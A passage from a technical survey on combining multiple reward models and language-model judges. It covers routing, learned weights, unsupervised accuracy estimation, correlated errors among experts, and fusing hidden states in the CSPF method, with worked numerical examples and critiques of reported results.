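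The assumption of independence is easier to defend for helpfulness and harmlessness than for experts that all estimate overall human preference. If three such experts each give a response a 90 per cent chance of beating its reference, LSC gives it a 73 per cent chance, as if it had to pass three unrelated tests, even though all three are estimating the same thing. LSC can still be useful for penalising low scores in such cases, but the sum no longer represents a probability.

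Wang and colleagues combined a helpfulness model with a harmlessness model and compared LSC with the best weighted average of raw rewards. LSC did better both in reinforcement learning and when the combined score was used to select the best of up to 191 responses. However, a response counted as a win only if it beat the original model's median on both properties, which is very close to what LSC is designed to achieve. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors.

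The choice of reference score also matters. For helpfulness, the team sampled 64 responses per prompt and used their scores to train a predictor of typical scores, from which they took a median or a higher quantile as the reference. Training for helpfulness with a reference of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than training on the raw reward.

The example with responses A and B shows how a constant reference can fail. If we again add 3 to both of the third expert's scores and leave the reference at 0, LSC scores A higher than B, −0.57 to −0.98. A reference response to the same prompt would also have gained 3 points, so LSC would still have scored B higher.

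### Choosing one expert per prompt

All of these rules run every expert on every response, and a weak expert can make the result worse. Routing avoids both problems by choosing one expert for each prompt and using only its score. When the same expert scores both responses, the experts' scores don't need a common scale. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) introduces BayesianRouter, which chooses among four small reward models in two stages.

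In the offline stage, Wu and Lu ran the four models on 50,402 pairs with known preferences and recorded which models picked the preferred response. A small language model turns the prompt and the two responses into a vector, from which the router computes an ability score for each reward model. Training again uses the Bradley-Terry loss, this time to compare the reward models. When one model is right about a pair and another is wrong, the loss pushes the first model's ability score above the second's. The router also learns to predict whether each model will be right, which lets it learn from pairs where the models agree.

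The online stage happens while a language model trains on its own responses, for which no human labels exist. The router has a probability distribution over the weights that determine each reward model's ability score, initially centred on the offline values. For each pair of responses, it draws a random set of weights for every reward model and selects the model with the highest resulting score. This method, called Thompson sampling, sometimes selects models for which there is little evidence. The router then updates the distribution according to how low the language model's training loss was on the selected model's label. But a low loss only means that the label was easy for the language model to fit, and people might still disagree with it.

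Language models trained with BayesianRouter did better than those trained with any single reward model on all five of Wu and Lu's benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compared responses with those of the starting model, the win rate was 63.23 per cent, against 61.86 for the best single reward model and 60.75 for a majority vote of all four reward models. LASER, an earlier router that picks one reward model for a whole batch of prompts, reached 60.50. The lead over the best single reward model ranged from 0.4 to 2.5 points across the five benchmarks. The largest lead was on MT-Bench, where 2.5 points is only two of the 80 questions.

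Wu and Lu also tested how often the offline router chose a reward model that judged the pair correctly. On held-out pairs from HelpSteer3, one of the two datasets used to train it, the router did so 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 81.4 per cent for the best single model and 83.2 per cent for a majority vote. On RewardBench 2, which was not in the training data, the router reached 87.92 per cent and the best single model 87.65 per cent, a difference of about eight pairs out of 2,939. When Wu and Lu replayed the RewardBench 2 pairs with online updates, the router's accuracy rose only to 88.23 per cent. Both test sets leave out pairs that all four models got wrong, which raises every figure.

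Most of the router's advantage therefore disappeared on new data. The online stage also depends on training a language model, so a judge that only scores finished responses could use only the offline stage.

Choosing an expert separately for each pair of responses can also produce cyclic preferences, even though each expert is consistent. A router that reads only the prompt avoids this because the same expert scores every response to that prompt.

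### Learning how much each expert counts

A judge can also use all the experts but give them different weights:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \tilde{s}_k(x,y).$$

Developers can fit the weights to human votes with the Bradley-Terry loss. With three experts, this is a logistic regression with three coefficients on the differences between the two responses' scores. An expert that doesn't help predict the votes can get a weight of zero, and one whose scores usually favor the response voters rejected can get a negative weight. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network could also capture interactions, for instance that a very low score for truthfulness should cancel a high score for style.

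Sprejer and colleagues tested both approaches with ten language-model judges, each of which rated responses on one criterion, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. The task was to predict the ratings of their simulated personas on 2,000 examples. They measured success by R-squared, the share of the variance in the ratings that the predictions explain:

| Method | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.578 |
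| Sum of one learned curve per judge | 0.575 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Mean of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Best single judge | 0.353 |

The mean did far better than the best single judge, probably because the personas' ratings reflected several criteria and each judge covered only one. The neural network did only slightly better than the sum of separate curves, which suggests that interactions between the judges mattered little.

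The gain from learning is harder to interpret, because R-squared is lower when predictions are on the wrong scale, even if they rank responses correctly. The linear regression seems to have taken the mean of the judges' scores as its input. If so, it only rescaled and shifted that mean, and more than half of the gain from 0.498 to 0.578 would not change any pairwise choice.

The same problem affects the team's robustness test, which made the judges harsher, more generous or less likely to use the ends of the scale. The R-squared of the mean fell by up to 40 per cent, while the learned methods held up well. But a judge that is uniformly harsher or more generous, like a human rater who is, still makes the same pairwise choices.

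The choice of target mattered more than the choice of method. When Sprejer and colleagues predicted the average rating of all 14 personas instead of the rating of one persona picked at random, R-squared for the sum of curves rose from 0.575 to 0.695. The random persona's rating is harder to predict because no combination of scores can predict which persona was picked. For a single fixed persona, R-squared ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student.

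Learned weights also reflect the priorities of the people who supply the ratings. The judges for harmlessness, honesty and depth of explanation contributed least to the predictions, so a developer who wants harmlessness to count would have to enforce it separately. This ranking is rough, because the team based it on the statistical significance of each judge's contribution rather than its size.

Another option is to set the weights from the ratings themselves. ENCORE, a method by Li, Chen and colleagues, combines ratings on separate safety rules and gives less weight to rules whose ratings have high entropy, meaning they are spread evenly over the scale. The researchers found that ratings on these rules tended to be worse at predicting which response people preferred.

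### Estimating accuracy without labels

The agreement among several evaluators is sometimes enough to estimate how accurate they are. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to combine verifiers, which are models that judge whether a response is correct.

Suppose three verifiers mark each response as right (+1) or wrong (−1), half of the responses are right, and the verifiers are accurate 90, 80 and 60 per cent of the time. If they make their errors independently, they agree more often than chance only because they all track correctness. The covariance between two verifiers with accuracies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ is then $(2\pi_1 - 1)(2\pi_2 - 1)$, which gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12 for the three pairs. Someone who knows only these three numbers can recover the accuracy of the first verifier:

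$$2\pi_1 - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12}} = 0.8, \qquad \pi_1 = 0.9.$$

The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean that all three verifiers are usually wrong. FUSE rules this out by assuming that most verifiers do better than chance. It also assumes that the verdicts of any three verifiers are independent once we know whether the response is correct.

Real verifiers often violate this second assumption, so FUSE looks for cut-offs between "right" and "wrong" that make the verdicts satisfy it as closely as possible. It then estimates each verifier's accuracy, uses the estimates to calculate how likely each response is to be correct, and fits a weighted combination of the original scores to those probabilities.

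Lee and colleagues tested FUSE by using it to choose one response from 50 or 100 attempts at the same question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with responses written by Llama 3.3 70B, FUSE picked a correct answer 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 57.6 per cent for choosing the response with the highest mean score. Weaver, a competing method that had correct labels for 5 per cent of the questions, reached 64.1 per cent. On a selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, FUSE scored 54.3 per cent, only 2.2 points better than picking a response at random, and choosing by mean score was slightly worse than random at 51.4 per cent.

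These benchmarks all have correct answers, and FUSE's assumptions fit non-verifiable tasks poorly. A eulogy is not simply correct or incorrect, so FUSE would have to treat something else as the hidden truth, such as whether most readers would prefer it to another eulogy. However, FUSE estimates whatever best explains the agreement between the verifiers. On a maths problem this is plausibly correctness, but on a eulogy it might be the reward models' shared preference for length rather than what readers prefer.

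FUSE would also get very little signal from the experts in CSPF. Their accuracies on LM-Arena are 60.43, 54.59 and 48.62 per cent, so the third does slightly worse than chance. If their errors were independent, the three covariances between them would be about 0.019, −0.006 and −0.003. Even with 100,000 pairs, each estimate would have a sampling error of about 0.003, as large as the smallest covariance, and a shared bias toward longer responses could easily outweigh all three. FUSE also needs at least four verifiers, because it checks for independence by comparing several pairs of them.

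### The score-level baselines for CSPF

Zhang and colleagues compared CSPF with two rules that use only the final scores of the same three experts. One is the mean of the standardised scores, which they call RM Ensemble, and the other is a version of LSC. The table compares both rules with Skywork-Reward-V2, the strongest of the three experts. Its last column gives accuracy on PPE, excluding pairs the human voter called a tie.

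| Judge | LM-Arena (%) | PPE off6 (%) | PPE non-tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 alone | 60.43 | 60.24 | 67.59 |
| Mean of three experts | 56.49 | 58.93 | 65.28 |
| LSC over three experts | 56.58 | 59.54 | 66.13 |

Both rules did worse than Skywork alone on all three measures. They trailed it by almost 4 points on LM-Arena but only 0.7 to 1.3 on PPE off6, perhaps because OffsetBias scored below chance on LM-Arena but reached 55.79 per cent on PPE off6. In the coding part of PPE, LSC scored 61.50 per cent against Skywork's 60.60, so the weaker experts were useful for some prompts. LSC fell 2.3 points behind Skywork in the maths part.

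The low accuracy on LM-Arena is roughly what one would expect from weighting unequally accurate experts equally. If the three experts each cast one vote and made independent errors, the majority would be right 56.8 per cent of the time. Taking the mean differs slightly from a majority vote, since one large margin can outweigh two small ones, and real experts share some of their errors. Still, the calculation shows that equal weighting can lose several percentage points of accuracy even without shared errors.

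Equal weighting works better when the models are about equally good. In Lee and colleagues' test on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, the verifiers were similar in strength and nearly independent. Choosing the response with the highest mean score gave a correct answer 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.7 per cent for the best single verifier. Wu and Lu's majority vote beat every single model on HelpSteer3, where the four models were within 4 points of each other. It lost to the best model on RewardBench 2, where they were 10 points apart.

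The LSC baseline is not a full test of Wang and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues set each expert's reference to its median standardised score over all the LM-Arena training responses and use that reference for every prompt. A constant reference of this kind made results worse in Wang and colleagues' own experiment. Standardising the scores first also changes the probabilities that the formula gives. If an expert's scores have a standard deviation of 5, a lead of 5 points over the reference originally implied a 99 per cent chance of winning. After standardisation, the lead is 1 and the chance is 73 per cent.

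Neither baseline learns weights from the votes. Both use the LM-Arena training responses only to set the scale and, for LSC, the reference. CSPF's 11.5-point lead over LSC on LM-Arena therefore includes the benefit of learning from votes as well as any benefit of using hidden states. Learning from votes can account for a large part of the lead, since Skywork alone rose from 60.43 to 66.26 per cent when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same votes.

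Fitting a weighted sum of the three scores to those votes would help to separate the two effects. The sum could match Skywork alone by giving the other two experts zero weight. If the experts gave only independent yes-or-no judgments, it could do no better than Skywork on LM-Arena, because the other two are too weak to outvote Skywork even when they agree. But scores also show the size of each expert's margin, so in a fitted sum the other two could decide the result when Skywork's scores for the two responses are nearly equal.

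## When another reward model adds information

Adding a second reward model to Skywork helps only if it is sometimes right where Skywork is wrong. When scores are on a common scale, a reward model's error is the difference between its score and the score that human preferences would justify. Reward models are complementary when their errors differ enough for a combined judge to use one to correct another.

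Two reward models can disagree even when combining them would not help. Suppose someone copies Skywork's verdicts and reverses 20 per cent of them at random. The copy disagrees with Skywork on those pairs, but it contains no new information about the responses, so no way of combining the two can beat Skywork alone.

Labels are not a reliable guide either. Zhang and colleagues assembled seven candidate experts for CSPF and gave each a role:

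| Expert | Model version | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | general-purpose anchor |
| OffsetBias | Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | bias-aware preference |
| ArmoRM | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | several quality criteria |
| AceMath | AceMath-7B-RM | maths |
| AceCodeRM | AceCodeRM-7B | code |
| SARM | Llama-SARM-4B | factuality and focus |
| URM | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | attributes and calibration |

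AceMath would complement Skywork if it correctly predicted human votes on maths prompts where Skywork failed to. But votes do not always follow correctness, so a model that specialises in correct maths may predict them no better. Two general-purpose models could complement each other better if their developers trained them on different people's preferences.

### Counting correlated experts

Suppose $J$ experts score a response, and each score equals the response's true quality plus an error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If any two errors have correlation $\rho$, their covariance is $\rho\sigma^2$. The variance of the average error is the sum of the $J$ variances and the $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

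$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

With independent errors, the variance would be $\sigma^2/J$. The effective number of experts is the number of independent experts whose average would be as accurate as the actual one:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}.$$

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, point out that this is the continuous-score version of a correction that the statistician Leslie Kish described for surveys. For several correlations, it gives:

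| Error correlation | 3 experts | 7 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 7.00 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of 0.6, going from three experts to seven adds very little. Three experts with a correlation of 0.3 are more useful than any number with a correlation of 0.6. A developer may therefore gain more by replacing an expert than by adding one.

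Researchers have measured such correlations mainly among language-model judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the test set. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Just over half of these shared mistakes came from overusing the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5 per cent of all items.

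Choosing judges from different model families reduces the correlation between their errors but does not remove it. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. The 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove shared errors. In the same study's repeated samples of 100 pairs, a test that pooled all the votes as if they were independent gave a significant result 79 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a test that counted each pair once.

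Combining judges can help even when their effective number is low. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school maths problems. The model that wrote the attempts was very weak, and only 41 per cent of the problems had at least one correct attempt. Choosing the attempt with the highest average score across the five judges gave a correct answer for 10.0 per cent of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than a single judge achieved on average. The best single judge reached 7.5 per cent, and the difference between that and the five-judge result was within the margin of error.

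### When a weaker expert helps

The formula for the effective number assumes that all experts are equally noisy. If expert $j$ has an error standard deviation of $\sigma_j$, the variance of the plain mean becomes

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left(\sum_j \sigma_j^2 + 2\sum_{j<k}\rho\,\sigma_j\sigma_k\right).$$

If three experts' errors have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 2 and a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the variances add up to 9 and the covariance terms to 4.8. The mean therefore has an error variance of 13.8/9, or 1.53, compared with 1.00 for the best expert alone. Even if the errors were independent, the mean would only match the best expert.

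The two weaker experts still add some useful information. The variance is lowest, at 0.93, when the best expert has a weight of 10/12 and the others have 1/12 each. This is 7 per cent lower than the variance of the best expert alone, a far smaller reduction than one might expect from tripling the number of experts.

With two experts, the weaker one deserves a positive weight only if

$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_{\text{best}}}{\sigma_{\text{weaker}}}.$$

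An expert twice as noisy as the best one therefore needs an error correlation with it below 0.5 to get a positive weight. At exactly 0.5, the weaker expert is equivalent to the best one plus random noise, like the altered copy of Skywork's verdicts, and its ideal weight is zero. Above 0.5, the ideal weight is negative, because subtracting part of the weaker expert's score cancels some of their shared error. This would work only if developers could estimate the correlation precisely.

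Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* that a majority vote also gives weak members too much influence. Their method, FLIP, has a small language model guess the instruction from a response, then scores the response by how many words the guess shares with the real instruction. They compared FLIP alone with a majority vote of FLIP and three other methods, which asked the same small model to rate each response, choose the best from a list, or compare responses in pairs.

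The task was to find the best of four responses in RewardBench 2, where random guessing gets 25 per cent right. Averaged over 13 small models, FLIP scored 34.5 per cent and the vote 20.4. The other three methods scored between 17.3 and 21.0 on their own, partly because the researchers counted ties and unreadable outputs as errors. In the vote, three poor methods therefore overruled a better one. One of the few exceptions was a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters judging maths responses, where two of the other methods did better than FLIP and the vote reached 32.0 per cent, just above the best single method at 31.8. Each vote combined methods run on one model, so the result provides little evidence about combining different models.

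### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

Developers often treat disagreement among experts as a warning that a score may be wrong. This can catch an error that one expert makes alone, but not a common error, which several experts make on the same response. Suppose three experts give the eulogy with the clocks 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. The average is right if readers value the eulogy at 2.0, but if they value it at 1.0, all three experts have overrated its imagery by about a point. The disagreement among the experts is the same in both cases.

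Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. If we write $q$ for the true quality of a response and $e_j$ for expert $j$'s error, then for any quantity $h$ that varies from response to response,

$$q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h).$$

If quality were $q + h$ instead of $q$, and every expert underrated it by an extra $h$, the scores would be the same. No statistic computed from the scores alone can therefore distinguish the two cases.

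Disagreement can even be highest when the average is most accurate. If we measure disagreement $D$ as the mean squared distance of the scores from their average, and no expert favours or penalises a whole prompt relative to the others, then

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho), \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] + \text{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2.$$

With three experts and $\sigma = 1$, an error correlation of 0.6 gives a disagreement of 0.27 and an error variance of 0.73. With independent errors, disagreement rises to 0.67 and the error variance falls to 0.33. A developer who picks the pool with the least disagreement may therefore pick the one with the most correlated errors.

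The study of advertisements by Ai and colleagues is an example of judges that disagreed often but still shared errors. They combined eight leading language models by majority vote to predict how readers would compare two placements of an advertisement, with a tie as a possible answer:

| Judge | Ad labelled as sponsored (%) | Ad not labelled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 48.14 | 50.32 |
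| Majority vote of eight | 47.87 | 50.43 |
| Small model trained on readers' choices | 50.54 | 55.76 |

The eight models agreed with one another only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.4 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, a majority vote keeps any bias that most of them share. Seven of the eight favoured placing an unlabelled advertisement at the end of the response, while readers preferred it late in the text but before the end. Six of the eight also tended to prefer whichever version came second. When the advertisement was labelled, readers also liked it best at the end, and the trained model's lead over the vote was only half as large.

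Biases that run in opposite directions can cancel. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used nine reward models to train systems that fill in missing parts of images. HPSv2 scored bright images with vivid colours higher, while PickScore scored them lower. According to GPT-4's ratings on BrushBench, one of the study's two benchmarks, PickScore was the best single reward model for one image system and HPSv2 for the other. A simple ensemble came second both times, so it was a safer choice for a developer who did not know which bias would suit the system. However, the ensemble could still reward exploitable features, and Yuan and colleagues had to recalibrate it.

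To detect a shared error, researchers need evidence from outside the pool, such as human votes. But noise in those votes can look like a shared error. Suppose voters split 70 to 30 on every pair, and three perfect experts always choose the more popular response. Each expert contradicts 30 per cent of the votes, and all three contradict the same ones. Although none of them has made a mistake, their measured error correlation and their effective number are both 1.

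Afrin and Shihab show that two independent measurements of quality solve this problem, because the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other. For preference data, these could be votes by two people on the same pair, but LM-Arena has almost no pairs with two votes. Other learned judges are a poor substitute. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found that the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. This disagreement also casts some doubt on the team's estimate that a pool of four judges counts as about 1.5, since that estimate used a single learned judge to measure quality.

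### CSPF with one to seven experts

Zhang and colleagues tested how pool size affects CSPF's accuracy by adding experts one at a time and keeping the rest of its structure fixed. They started with Skywork, then added OffsetBias, ArmoRM, AceMath, AceCodeRM, SARM and URM in that order, training each version with three random seeds. Accuracy rose when they added OffsetBias and peaked with ArmoRM. Every larger pool scored lower than this pool of three on LM-Arena, PPE off6 and PPE's non-tie pairs, with the largest drops on the two PPE measures.

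Adding OffsetBias helped even though its own scores did slightly worse than chance on LM-Arena. CSPF also receives OffsetBias's hidden states and learns from votes how to use them. So the accuracy of an expert's scores is a poor guide to what it can add to a fused judge.

CSPF with three experts was 0.5 points more accurate on PPE off6 than the adapter that used only Skywork. It gained 1.2 points on instruction-following prompts and 0.9 on coding prompts, but lost 0.3 on maths prompts. The two extra experts may not explain all of these differences, because the adapter also had a simpler structure and shorter training. Adding AceMath, which specialises in maths, lowered the overall figures. Zhang and colleagues give only overall figures for the larger pools, so AceMath may have helped on maths and hurt elsewhere.

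CSPF's fusion module could in principle learn to ignore an unhelpful expert, so equal weighting cannot explain why the larger pools did worse. But each new expert adds parameters that the module has to fit to the same number of votes. The module may then learn patterns that don't hold outside the training data, which would be consistent with the larger drops on PPE. Another possible cause is the auxiliary loss that pulls the experts' shared representations together. It compares 3 pairs of experts in a pool of three and 21 in a pool of seven, including pairs such as a maths model and a factuality model. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

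The team also added the models in only one order, testing seven of the 64 possible pools that include Skywork. AceCodeRM, SARM and URM were added only after AceMath, so any of them might have improved the three-model pool if added on its own. Testing those three additions would take little compute and would show whether three is the best size or AceMath was a bad fourth choice.

OffsetBias and ArmoRM may be less complementary than their roles suggest. Their names show that both are based on Llama 3 8B, while this version of Skywork is based on Qwen3. Models with the same base can inherit the same errors, and sharing data or intermediate models in later training would make this more likely. *SynthAVE*'s figures suggest that two judges from one family typically overlap more than two from different families. But ArmoRM still improved a pool that already contained OffsetBias, so it probably added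 some information. Zhang and colleagues don't report the correlations among their experts' errors, which would show how much the two have in common.

### Which expert CSPF relies on

Zhang and colleagues used group-Shapley attribution to see how much each expert contributes to CSPF's scores. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a team's payoff among its members. Here the experts are the members, the payoff is the reward for one response, and all the signals from one expert form a group.

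The researchers first compute the reward $F(T)$ for every subset $T$ of the experts, replacing the signals of any missing expert with their averages over the training data. With three experts, there are eight subsets, including the empty one. Expert $k$'s value is the average change in reward when it joins, over all the orders in which the experts could join:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{T \subseteq C \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|C|-|T|-1)!}{|C|!}\,\big[F(T \cup \{k\}) - F(T)\big],$$

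where $C$ is the full pool. They then turn the values into shares by dropping the signs and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{|\phi_k|}{\sum_{j \in C}|\phi_j|}.$$

On 200 random responses from PPE, Skywork usually had the largest share under CSPF, but OffsetBias or ArmoRM had larger shares than usual on some responses. The shares under LSC were more even and varied less. Zhang and colleagues also found less variation under LSC in a sample of 2,000 responses, and they conclude that CSPF combines the experts flexibly rather than just averaging them.

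These shares describe the score of a single response, so they can mislead readers about which expert determined the result of a comparison. Suppose Skywork adds 1.0 to the rewards of both eulogies, OffsetBias adds 0.2 to the one with the clocks and subtracts 0.2 from the plain one, and ArmoRM adds nothing. Skywork's share is 83 per cent for each eulogy, but its contributions cancel in the comparison, and the whole margin of 0.4 comes from OffsetBias. The shares also ignore signs, so they don't show whether an expert raised or lowered the reward.

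Correlated experts make the shares harder to interpret. If two experts always supplied the same signals and CSPF treated them alike, they would split the credit equally, even if the judge could do just as well with only one. Replacing one expert's signals with averages while keeping the other's also creates combinations that rarely or never appeared in CSPF's training data, so its rewards for them may be unreliable.

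Even accurate shares would not show that the variation is useful. A fusion module could also rely on different experts for different responses because it overfitted its training votes or reacted to irrelevant features such as formatting. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the shares were related to the correctness of CSPF's verdicts. One test would be to replace OffsetBias's signals for both responses in every test pair with their averages, then count how many verdicts change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. If the two numbers were about equal, CSPF's reliance on OffsetBias would vary without improving its accuracy.

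## Reading and fusing hidden states

The gain from adding OffsetBias suggests that an expert's hidden states can contain useful information that its scores lack. The case for reading hidden states has four premises: a reward model computes its score from a hidden state, reducing that state to one number discards information, some of the discarded information predicts human preference, and a limited number of votes is enough to learn to extract it.

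### What a score leaves out

A reward model computes its score from a hidden state, usually that of the last token, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). ArmoRM also uses hidden states, but it computes 19 quality scores from them and weights the scores according to the prompt (Nadaf, 2026, *reward-lens*).

This holds only for the last layer, but CSPF reads its experts' hidden states three-quarters of the way through their layers. At that depth, the last token's hidden state does not determine the score, because the remaining layers can still bring in information from earlier tokens. A judge that reads only this state may therefore miss information reflected in the score, which is a reason to give it the scores as well.

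The loss of information follows from the form of the head. If $v$ is a change to the hidden state with $w^\top v = 0$, then

$$w^\top (h + v) + b = w^\top h + b.$$

The older, Llama-based Skywork model that Nadaf examined has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, which can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. A good judge should ignore most of these directions, since they may encode a response's topic or language, and others could make its judgments worse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to reduce reward models' biases related to length, uncertainty and position. If a probe can find the direction that encodes length, a readout trained on votes can find it too and reward long responses.

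Much of the evidence that hidden states predict preference comes from language-model judges. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes gave more accurate preferences than the judges' written verdicts across four model families and six datasets. Girrbach and colleagues found usable information even in the activations of Prometheus, a judge that failed to follow two of their scoring prompts. But written ratings from 1 to 10 are coarse, and a judge that gives two responses the same rating cannot choose between them. A reward model's score is continuous and rarely ties, so reading its hidden states may help less.

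Careless testing can also make hidden states look far more informative than they are. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) initially reported that a frozen language model's hidden states could be used to predict which reply people preferred, with 95.2 per cent accuracy for a small evaluator and 84.5 per cent for a linear probe. The evaluator compared two replies, and the test always put the preferred one first. When Kirin swapped the replies, the evaluator's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 19.2 per cent, because it had mostly learned to pick the first reply. The linear probe was tested on data that overlapped with its training data.

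With these errors corrected, the evaluator scored 64.7 per cent and the linear probe 61.5 per cent. Always picking the longer reply would have scored 51.8 per cent on the probe's test pairs, so the hidden states contained information other than length. CSPF cannot learn to prefer the first response because it scores each response separately, but an overlap between training and test data would inflate its accuracy too. Kirin's model had also never been trained as a reward model, and a model with that training might hold more information about preference.

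The adapter that Zhang and colleagues trained on Skywork alone provides more direct evidence. It receives Skywork's score and hidden state, and it raised accuracy on LM-Arena by more than 6 points. Training on the score alone could hardly have produced this gain, because any function that rises with the score leaves every pairwise choice unchanged. The hidden state must therefore have contained information about votes that the score lacked. That information may come from general language training rather than from Skywork's training on preferences, because Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the same adapter does as well on the hidden states of the plain Qwen3 model on which Skywork is based.

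### How many votes a readout needs

The number of votes needed depends on what the readout has to learn. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a reward model that adapts to a new person after a few dozen ranked pairs. It has already learned a set of features from many other people's preferences, so it only has to estimate how much weight the new person gives to each. CSPF also has to find the useful features. Zhang and colleagues neither state how many LM-Arena pairs they used nor test CSPF with fewer, so it is hard to say how many votes it needs.

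Even a large number of votes may not be enough to train an accurate head. *OR Else* (2026) reports training a head with about a million parameters on a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama model. After three passes through 8,000 pairs, the head chose the preferred response in only 60 to 61 per cent of those same pairs. If the problem were too few votes, the head would normally have memorised them and done well on its training data. The low accuracy more likely means that the small model's hidden states contained little the head could use, that training was too short, or that the labels were inconsistent.

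The choice of training pairs also matters. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained linear heads on a frozen model that processes both images and text. The heads learned more from pairs generated automatically, for example by altering a real caption, than from the same number of pairs from a curated preference dataset.

### From hidden states to a reward

CSPF takes each expert's hidden states at three-quarters of the expert's depth, which for ArmoRM is the 24th of 32 layers. It then joins the last token's vector and the mean of the vectors for all response tokens into one vector $h_k$. For ArmoRM, those two vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so $h_k$ has 8,192.

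The next step is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's own entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Without it, an expert whose activations are simply larger could dominate the others early in training. Unlike the standardisation of scores, it uses only the numbers for one response. A projection layer then maps the result to a vector of a common length $d$:

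$$z_k(x,y) = P_k\big(\text{LN}_k(h_k(x,y))\big) \in \mathbb{R}^d.$$

Each expert has its own normalisation $\text{LN}_k$ and projection $P_k$, and training on votes adjusts both. In the single-expert adapter, a trained head $f$ turns the projected vector and the standardised score into a reward:

$$r(x,y) = f\big([\,z_k(x,y);\ \tilde s_k(x,y)\,]\big).$$

CSPF passes the projected vectors through its shared and private encoders and a fusion module. Its head then combines the output with the three standardised scores.

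The form of the head also affects accuracy. In *BaseReward* (2025), which covers reward models for images and text, a single linear layer performed worst of the heads tested, two layers performed best, and more layers did not help. Kirin found that a small nonlinear network outperformed the linear probe by 3.3 points, though about one of those points came from a change to the input.

### Why two models' vectors are not comparable

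The positions in two models' hidden states do not correspond, even when the states have the same length, as they do in ArmoRM and the older Skywork model. Training assigns the positions arbitrarily, and reordering them consistently throughout a network leaves all its outputs unchanged.

For example, suppose model A represents the eulogy with the clocks as (3, 1) and the plain one as (1, 2), and its head outputs the first number as the score. Model B is identical except that the two numbers are swapped, so its vectors are (1, 3) and (2, 1) and its head outputs the second number. Both models score the eulogies 3 and 1. But the cosine similarity between their vectors for the eulogy with the clocks is only 0.60, while the similarity between A's vector for that eulogy and B's vector for the plain one is 0.99, so comparing the vectors directly would match the wrong eulogies.

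A projection that swaps B's two numbers back would solve the problem here. Real models differ by much more than the order of their numbers, so CSPF has to learn the projections. The votes alone do not guarantee that the projected vectors line up, because a head that receives all three vectors side by side can learn separate weights for each expert. Alignment matters when one encoder processes every expert's vector, as in CSPF.

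### Choosing a layer

A reward model's own head reads the last layer, but several studies have found more useful information in earlier layers. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of language models on many tasks that use text embeddings, such as retrieval and classification. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. These were not reward models, whose last layers may be more useful for judging responses.

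Nadaf applied the final head's weights to the hidden state at each layer of reward models. In the older Skywork model, the gap between the preferred and the rejected response reached half its final size about 90 per cent of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it did so between 64 and 78 per cent of the way through, depending on the type of prompt, with wide variation between pairs. This suggests that the best layer differs between experts, whereas CSPF reads them all at the same relative depth. However, a newly trained readout can use information that the final head's weights miss, so it may work well at earlier layers.

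Zhang and colleagues tested seven depths with three choices of tokens, keeping the rest of CSPF the same. The table gives percentage accuracy on LM-Arena and PPE off6.

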